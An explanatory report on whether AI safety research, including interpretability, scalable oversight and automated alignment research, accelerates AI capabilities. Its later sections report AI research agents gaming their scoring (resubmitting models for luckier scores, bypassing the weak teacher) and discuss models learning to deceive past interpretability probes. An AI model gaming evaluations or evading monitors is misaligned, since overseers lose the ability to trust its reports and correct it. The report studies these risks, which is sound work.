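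The benefit nearly disappeared in the version that beat the transformer, a hybrid that kept two attention layers out of 12. Replacing H3 with Gated State Spaces raised the hybrid's perplexity only from 19.6 to 19.8, compared with 20.6 for the transformer. The hybrid therefore kept about four fifths of its advantage without H3, the layer that the toy tasks inspired. Much of the rest of the work on H3 went into FlashConv, a faster way to run state space models on graphics chips, which did not come from interpretability. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models up to Mamba, treats FlashConv as a direct predecessor of later methods.

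Poli and colleagues then built Hyena, using a longer list of toy tasks that they said were grounded in mechanistic interpretability. On sequences of 131,000 symbols, Hyena got associative recall right 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters roughly matched a GPT model of the same size (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with 18% less arithmetic in training, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. If that reduction holds for much larger models, it equals about two months of ordinary progress at the threefold annual fall in compute requirements that Scher and colleagues cite. Even at this size, it may not have saved any time, because the models trained on texts about 2,000 tokens long and Hyena became faster than the fastest attention software only somewhere between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

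Part of what the two teams borrowed predated the interpretability work. According to *Zoology* (2023), researchers had been testing neural networks on associative recall since 2014. Olsson and colleagues supplied the induction head task and, more importantly, a reason to think that such tasks mattered for language. Fu and colleagues could have found the weakness without that work, because both older models also fell short on associative recall, but they would have had less reason to design a new layer to address it.

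People already disagreed in 2023 about whether any of these gains lasted. *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023), a LessWrong post, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. One commenter replied that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but that none of the gains had reached the best models or survived an increase in scale. Extra structure that researchers build into networks usually loses its advantage once more computing power is available. The commenter also warned that because so few of these advances last, we learn little from each failure, and one that did last could matter a great deal.

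Models related to H3 have since reached the market. One is AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, which combines Mamba layers with attention. But Jamba is a hybrid, and in the H3 experiments the hybrids gained least from the ideas taken from induction heads.

### The 2023 argument over publishing

Concern about H3 helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation, and of no case in which making a network easier to interpret had directly made it more capable. They were not very reassured by this, because they thought a tool's potential for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, there might be so few examples only because the tools were still too weak to help with either.

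They recommended publishing in stages, starting with a small trusted circle when a finding looked useful for capabilities. They would be most careful with basic insights into how networks work, and much less careful with probes or another example of a known mechanism. They also argued against secrecy, noting that alignment probably needs many people building on one another's results, and that newcomers need public work to learn from and to build a reputation.

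Nate Soares of MIRI, which by default does not publish its research, thought interpretability research would eventually have to become secret. He guessed that the field was not yet close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stunt growth the field badly needed. But if the field succeeded well enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious capability gains before it made anyone safe, so researchers would have to go private before then. His ideal was a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other and promised not to use them to build stronger systems. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

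One researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected went further. He thought that aligning a language model would require understanding it well enough to write a model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood networks that well would also know how to improve them enormously. If he is right, interpretability research cannot be divided into a part that is safe to publish and a part that is not.

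Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, since work that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. He wanted a large field with many academics, including some excited about capabilities, and thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard for such a field. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. He thought RLHF deserved at least as much scrutiny as interpretability.

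In the discussion of H3, a critic argued that most uses of any new insight will be for capabilities, because capabilities research is easier and employs far more people. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable may change little if many already exist, whereas a single workable alignment method could change a lot. This is a good reply about ordinary findings, which capabilities researchers could replace easily, but it works less well for the rare deep insight that Soares had in mind, because perhaps nobody else is about to find it.

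Another commenter would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models. He thought such tools improve only when thousands of people use and modify them. On the invented scale of one unit of alignment progress a year, the tools would have to add more than half a unit to justify that trade. Six months is several times Christiano's estimate of the speedup from ChatGPT, so this commenter favoured publishing even though he expected far more spillover from good interpretability than anybody has found so far.

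### Interpretability as a product

In late 2025 Nanda's team set out what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards specific safety problems in current models, with measurable tasks to show whether a method helped. The change makes it easier to tell good work from bad, but it also brings the research closer to the labs' commercial work, because product teams can also use a method that demonstrably changes how a current model behaves. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking, in which a model games its training tasks, as both safety and capabilities work.

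Other companies sell interpretability directly. Goodfire, a start-up, raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. When themanxloiner asked on LessWrong (*themanxloiner's shortform*) whether this was a big deal, one commenter replied that there was now a company whose whole offering was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, answered that this was only one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits.

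He thought the leading labs were unlikely customers because there are so few of them that any deal would have to be enormous, and because they could easily copy the technique and use it without Goodfire. He promised not to work on self-improving superintelligence but declined to rule out selling to the labs. He said Goodfire might reasonably sell, among other things, techniques that help with alignment and also bring a "small but bounded" gain in capabilities, such as reducing hallucinations. His critic pointed out that a lab could buy the company.

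Goodfire's public case is mostly about what its tools should eventually do. The company's *On optimism for interpretability* describes tools that should trace a model's bad behaviour to particular parts of the model and its training data. Its example is the sycophantic version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's expert testers felt was "off" before release, though they couldn't pin down why. Goodfire's *Intentional design* compares training to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket and proposes guiding what a model learns during training. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution spoke of blue-chip customers and a remarkable series of results when introducing *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders. Customers and a high valuation are evidence that people expect interpretability to be useful, but they don't show that it has made a leading model more capable.

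*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. Its method uses probes to read a model's internal signals about whether a statement is accurate, then uses those readings as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model learned to hallucinate less and to correct its hallucinations, without the expense of an outside judge checking every answer. The gain is real and came by the most commercially interesting route, but it was on one behaviour in an experiment. Safety researchers would also want fewer hallucinations, as with InstructGPT.

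*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, makes a broader claim. It credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models, particularly the study of attention sinks (words that a model attends to heavily regardless of their meaning) and of internal values far larger than the rest. The essay counts informal tinkering as interpretability. By that definition the field has clearly helped capabilities, but engineers who want faster models do much of the tinkering and would do it without safety funding, so it is little evidence of what happens when someone funds interpretability for safety.

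Interpretability could also bring in revenue without making models more capable. Amodei has written that the law requires some assessments to be explainable, which rules out AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. If interpretability removed that obstacle, the labs could sell existing models to new customers.

### Training on interpretability signals

The early 2026 dispute over Goodfire was more about damaging the tools that safety researchers rely on than about speeding up AI. If a lab uses a probe to detect deceptive thinking and penalises the model whenever the probe fires, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe's reading would be the same in both cases. Some safety researchers call training against a probe in this way "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep interpretability out of training so that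 it can still be used to test what training has done.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, another LessWrong post, raised this objection but noted that Goodfire's approach may be different. Instead of penalising a detected thought, the company breaks each training update into meaningful components and chooses which to apply. The author did not know whether that removed the problem. In a reply, Steven Byrnes gave no opinion on Goodfire but argued that some AI designs could become safer if interpretability fed into the reward. He compared this to human compassion, which he believes has an innate basis in the brain.

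In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda defended the research. He argued that some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because someone is watching. All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He expected less damage if the probe stayed fixed, since researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. He thought that if a lab kept retraining the probe during the run, the model would eventually become hard to probe at all. He also guessed that using these methods purely for capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would do less harm to auditing than using them to make a model safe.

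Nanda's critics mainly feared that labs would not wait for the research. One argued that if a technique seemed to cure reward hacking, companies would adopt it unless somebody had already proved that it taught models to hide things. Nanda first replied that adding probes to the labs' training systems would be a massive pain. Another commenter thought it would take a few days, because a lab could run the probe on finished answers and add the result to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". He also pointed out that the reward models used in RLHF have often been little more than a probe on a network's final layer, so labs have been doing something similar for years without obvious harm to interpretability.

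If training on probes ruins them, the field loses time and also some of the safety that interpretability researchers have already produced. The simple spillover argument omits this second loss.

### Weaker evidence than for RLHF

The evidence that interpretability has sped up AI progress is much weaker than the evidence for RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The best-documented spillover came from test tasks borrowed from interpretability research, which led to an efficiency gain equal to perhaps two months of progress in models far too small to matter commercially. Even that estimate is generous, because some of the tasks were already available and the gain may not have held at larger scale.

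The safety benefits are hard to find too. Nanda, who has reason to think well of the field, wrote in 2026 that researchers had not really shown that using model internals achieves anything important yet, apart from probes that detect misuse. He described the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental. A funder who counts interpretability's small spillover in its favour also has to ask how much the same work has improved safety. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right about proportionality, spillover and safety benefits will grow together.

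This is most likely to change through rewards taken from a model's internals. A probe-based reward only has to improve the post-training that labs already do, whereas a new architecture has to beat the transformer at enormous scale before anyone will adopt it. Such a reward would also reach products by the same route as RLHF. It would be a sign of this change if a leading lab used these rewards in its main models and showed that they beat ordinary ratings at the same cost. Outsiders might be slow to hear of it, because labs have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret.

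## Do AI-assisted oversight and automated alignment research speed up AI development?

A lab that trains a model on human ratings depends on the raters being right, and raters make more mistakes as the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Raters would reward code that looked good, and training would produce more of it. Scalable oversight is research into ways of judging such work, usually with help from other AI systems.

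Ngo's *What just happened?* names three proposals from around 2018. One was Irving's debate method, described earlier. Another, Christiano's iterated amplification, would combine many systems that imitate people into a more capable one. The third, Leike's recursive reward modelling, would train AI assistants with human feedback, then use them to help people judge more difficult work.

Labs also have a commercial reason to want better oversight methods. Reinforcement learning can't improve a model at legal strategy or research planning unless the lab can tell good work from bad. Ngo thinks judging such work might be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most oversight research to be good enough to create training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones. If he is right, this research will speed up capabilities without providing most of the safety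 benefit.

### Training on AI feedback

The first method of this kind to become well known was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking which answers were harmful. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles, and trained the model in two stages.

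1. The team gave the model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They told the model to criticise its own answer in light of a principle, then to rewrite it. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

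People still rated helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained entirely on human feedback. The team had told them to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Part of the improvement was therefore that the new model refused less, which customers also want.

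Bai and colleagues said that they wanted to "scale supervision", which they said would work only if the supervising model's ability grows along with that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned. They also wanted to change a model's training goals without collecting new human labels. That would appeal to any product team, since RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels.

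The experiment replaced human labels only for harmlessness, so it didn't show that AI feedback makes a model more capable. But a lab could use the same method with principles about other qualities. Bai and colleagues also tested AI judges on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Judges that reasoned step by step performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them. That result is useful to every lab that pays for ratings. Commercial teams with large labelling bills also had good reason to look for it, so the safety motive probably brought it forward by months rather than years.

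The safety benefit is harder to judge. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how a model makes decisions. Ngo's impression is that Anthropic now relies on AI help too widely and haphazardly to reliably track whether its current models are deceiving it.

### Grading each step of the reasoning

OpenAI's work on mathematics is a harder case, because its safety goal and its capabilities goal were almost the same. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared outcome supervision, which trains a reward model only on whether the final answer to a problem is right, with process supervision, which trains it on whether each step of the working is right.

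"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues for grading each step of a model's reasoning on safety grounds, because models trained on outcomes regularly reach the correct answer by bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. Step-by-step grades are easier for people to follow and reward reasoning that people endorse. The paper also states that a single logical error can derail a long solution, so catching errors is essential to improving a model's reasoning.

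A model built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To get the most from the contractors' time, the team showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. The final training set had 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and the score for a solution with $n$ steps was the product of these probabilities:

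$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

One doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. A ten-step solution scores 0.60 if every step has a probability of 95%, but only 0.06 if one of those steps falls to 10%.

Lightman and colleagues had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores. The process-supervised reward model chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The outcome-supervised one did only slightly better than taking the most common answer among the solutions.

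The team then tried recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions to each.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
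| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

This comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different data. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using labels from the large reward model in place of the contractors' labels, and process supervision still performed better at every dataset size. An earlier team had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school mathematics, so the advantage may depend on the difficulty of the problems.

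### What reasoning models left out

Generating hundreds of solutions and choosing the best takes hundreds of times as much computation as generating one, so this was not yet a way to build a better product. Training the model that writes the solutions on the step grades would have required less computation per answer, and Lightman and colleagues called it a natural next step. In late 2024, labs began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Step grades could have been useful for training these models.

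Much of the published work on training such models uses a different reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the model gets credit only if the result passes. This is outcome supervision, the approach that did worse in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that checking outcomes with a program is attractive because it avoids two problems with step graders. A step grader is itself a trained model that needs labelled steps to learn from, and another model can learn to fool it. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained directly on step grades can exploit quirks in the grader without reasoning any better.

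Researchers have kept trying to make step grades practical. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the contractors' labels with automatic ones, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trained step graders without known correct answers. Step grading is harder for agents that take actions than for mathematics, because it is often unclear whether a single action was right until the task is over.

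The spillover from "Let's Verify Step by Step" therefore looks smaller than its scores suggest. Reasoning models still write out their working, a practice that predates 2023, but the published recipes mostly dropped the step grades. They also lost the safety benefit, since a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether people would endorse the reasoning. Labs keep their best recipes private, so step grades may matter more than outsiders can see, and the project may have taught OpenAI's staff things they used later.

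### The plan to automate alignment research

Leike has argued for years that labs should build AI systems to do alignment research, and this was the core of OpenAI's alignment plan when he worked there. The first such system would need to be trustworthy and about as good at alignment research as humans are. It would work out how to align a more capable successor, which would do the same for the next. People would need to align only the first system themselves, but they would still have to check each handover.

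Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers this an especially important use of AI labour. Its appeal is mostly the amount of work it could produce. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year, about 160 times as much as the roughly 620 people who did technical safety research in 2025.

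Anthropic tested a small version of automated alignment research in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a stand-in for scalable oversight, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with perfect training labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

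The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding. It did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer, which was usually right.

The tasks in this experiment were chat, mathematics and coding, so a method that worked at full scale would let any lab get more ability out of a strong model when good training labels were scarce. Both the safety benefit and the spillover depend on the method working at that scale, and neither appeared on Sonnet 4.

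### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. On Anthropic's own blog it has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure:

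- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into a harmful answer
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

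Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. Chen and colleagues scored an attempt on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. An attempt that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, and one that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

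The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they reduced the fault as measured by Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

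Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of the agents' lead was luck. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues also doubt that their volunteers represent the strongest researchers, since staff at leading labs may have more time, resources and incentive.

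In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents were optimising against the same Petri audit that produced these scores, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with many faults besides those ten.

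Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score, and none became a reported result. The researchers think a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or hide what it was doing. They also caution that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that an agent has nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

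### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the use of similar agents across a whole research organisation. The company announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

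The time agents spend working is a poor measure of research progress, as OpenAI acknowledges. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI gives alignment as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It also says that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace. Over the same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

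### Does paying for one build the other?

Ngo thinks the line between alignment and capabilities research has mostly disappeared. He objects that a model good at alignment research will obviously be good at capabilities research too. Both involve reading papers, writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed. He expects projects to automate alignment research to speed up AI self-improvement much more than their supporters predict. If such a project had existed a few years ago, he writes, it could easily have invented reasoning models.

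The August study supports the first half of this argument. Its agents ran on Opus 4.8, a general model that Anthropic had also released to customers, and did well at alignment experiments. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one by one, the shared results and the literature review seemed to help most, and neither is specific to alignment. A capabilities team could replace the deception benchmarks with coding benchmarks and reuse much of the software, which Anthropic has made public.

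But the study mostly used existing research ability. OpenAI's figures suggest that capabilities teams already have plenty of agents of their own, so the published software probably gives them little. The objection is much stronger against spending safety money to *train* models to be better researchers, especially at the conceptual reasoning that alignment needs, because every other research team at the lab could then use the improved model.

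One reply is that labs would build automated researchers anyway. OpenAI has a target date and a large commercial reason to meet it, so a safety team that joined the effort might change the date very little. Ngo answers, as he does about RLHF, that the "someone else" who would have done the work has often been another alignment researcher. That argument was strong in 2020, when it concerned a few dozen people, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's whole research organisation uses these tools every day.

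Carlsmith and others reply that a lab can direct the new labour towards safety. Whether this helps depends on how much the labour speeds up alignment research compared with capabilities research. In the invented example used earlier, dangerous systems are ten years away and the field makes one unit of alignment progress a year. If AI labour triples the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous systems arrive in three years and four months, and the field still makes ten units of progress by then. It makes only 6.7 units if the labour triples the speed of capabilities research but doubles that of alignment research, and 15 if the reverse is true.

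Even the neutral case has a drawback, because governments would have a third of the time to respond. A lab would have to act against its commercial interests to bring about the favourable case. At the five companies that Arb Research examined, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff, and AI labour divided the same way would go almost entirely to other work.

OpenAI's post offers some evidence that spare resources are redirected to other work. In August the company restricted experiments on Astra, its most capable model, because of signs that it had critical hacking abilities. Computing devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers' work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". AI labour is at least as easy to redirect, so a promise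 to use it for safety would need someone to enforce it.

### How the two skills could come apart

A capabilities researcher can usually tell whether an idea worked because the model scores higher on a test. Anthropic says alignment research often involves much "fuzzier" problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Irving and three colleagues, argues that this could make automated alignment research fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Agents would make systematic mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise, and neither people nor other agents would notice. A lab would then become confident that it had aligned a successor when it had not.

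Training may not fix this. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* points out that models can currently learn judgement from human examples that pair work that is easy to check with work that is harder to check, such as a proof with a mathematician's explanation of it. Once models go beyond what people can do, those examples run out and labs have to depend more on people's preferences, which are much less reliable.

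Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern based on their own results. They could try hundreds of ideas because the training for each took half an hour. The more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. They think alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The August study can't settle this because the faults it covered had benchmarks, which made the alignment research resemble capabilities research. In a better test, the same agents would do pairs of tasks that take human experts equally long, one on capabilities and one on an alignment question with no benchmark. Experts would then grade the results without knowing who produced them. Researchers could also plant known errors in alignment papers and count how many the agents catch. OpenAI already tracks how often its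 agents succeed on tasks of different lengths, but its post does not separate alignment tasks from the rest.

If agents did much worse on the alignment tasks than on the capabilities tasks, that would count against the plan, because the same spending would speed up capabilities and do less for safety. To answer Ngo, supporters would need to show that training a model on alignment research made it better at that research without making it better at capabilities research.

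## How can the side effects of safety research be measured and weighed?

RLHF, interpretability and scalable oversight all raise the questions of how much the work added to capability and how much it improved safety. Most answers so far have been guesses by people involved in the work. Some researchers have tried to do better, either by testing whether safety scores measure anything separate from capability or by estimating how much safety research as a whole has shortened AI timelines.

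### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets researchers compare models. If bigger models do better on a safety benchmark just because they are bigger, a lab can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for this kind of misrepresentation. They work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and at several universities. They took three steps to find out which benchmarks allow safetywashing.

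1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on one scale.
2. They combined each model's 12 results into a single capabilities score, using principal component analysis. This method chooses the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible.
3. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with the safest at the top, and measured how well that ranking matched the ranking by capability.

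If $z_1$ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and $w_1$ is the weight for that benchmark, the capabilities score is:

$$\text{capabilities score} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \cdots + w_{12} z_{12}$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model at the time, to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen.

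Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 100% if they are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five models lowers it from 100% to 90%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have an 81.5% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

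| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
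| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | It resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

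Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability. Benchmark scores correlated similarly with the computing power used in training. On some of the other benchmarks, more capable models did worse: they were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure whether people like a model's answers, which RLHF also optimises for. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY in scalable oversight experiments, and Ren and colleagues argue that many of the resulting methods are general capability work labelled as oversight. They point out that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean step-by-step feedback that improves mathematics performance, a description that fits the OpenAI experiments by Lightman and colleagues fairly well.

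Sometimes a better metric removes the problem. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, if a model states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, the Brier score is:

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on the model's accuracy. A model that assigns 70% confidence to its answers and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, while an equally well calibrated model with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy scores about 0.01. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for a metric based on the first term alone.

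### What a correlation leaves open

These correlations show whether a safety score tends to rise as models become more capable. They don't measure capabilities spillover, which is the effect of safety work on capability. A team could reduce the misconceptions in an existing model without making it better at anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. Work on resisting jailbreaks could have a commercial spillover, by making cautious companies willing to buy, even though jailbreak resistance correlates negatively with capability.

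If a safety property is highly correlated with capabilities, it tends to improve as labs build more capable models, so money spent on it mostly buys improvement that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

A low correlation with general capabilities doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero.

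The sample was also small. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be above 39% or below −39% about one time in 20, so a correlation like Discrim-Eval's 33.2% could easily be chance. Several of the models came from the same families, which weakens the evidence further. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations with capability can change. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky language questions, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

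Companies with the most computing power can also do the most alignment training, so safety and capability could rise together even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have had no chat training, are a partial check on this. MT-Bench scores still had a 64.2% correlation with capability among these models, so alignment training probably explains only part of the link.

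"Safetywashing" also makes the much bolder claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety research. The correlations support a narrower claim, that the popular alignment benchmarks are poor measures of alignment. A model that hides its aims until it is too powerful to stop might do well on all of them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, the benchmarks are failing to capture them. They also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so their results don't cover interpretability.

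### Testing one project at a time

Two years earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had proposed a test for individual projects in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Researchers would measure how much a new method improved a safety metric, then measure its effect on standard signs of general ability, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores. Work that improves both has what the paper calls capabilities externalities, and its effect on overall safety is unclear because more intelligence can reduce some dangers and increase others. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, ideally without changing general ability. Hendrycks later came up with the idea for the correlation study.

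Their example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a model meets something unfamiliar. More accurate image models are usually better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. They are more critical of training models on users' preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code, because users prefer smarter models.

Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this. They add that others are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Christiano's doubts about the timing of RLHF also support this view.

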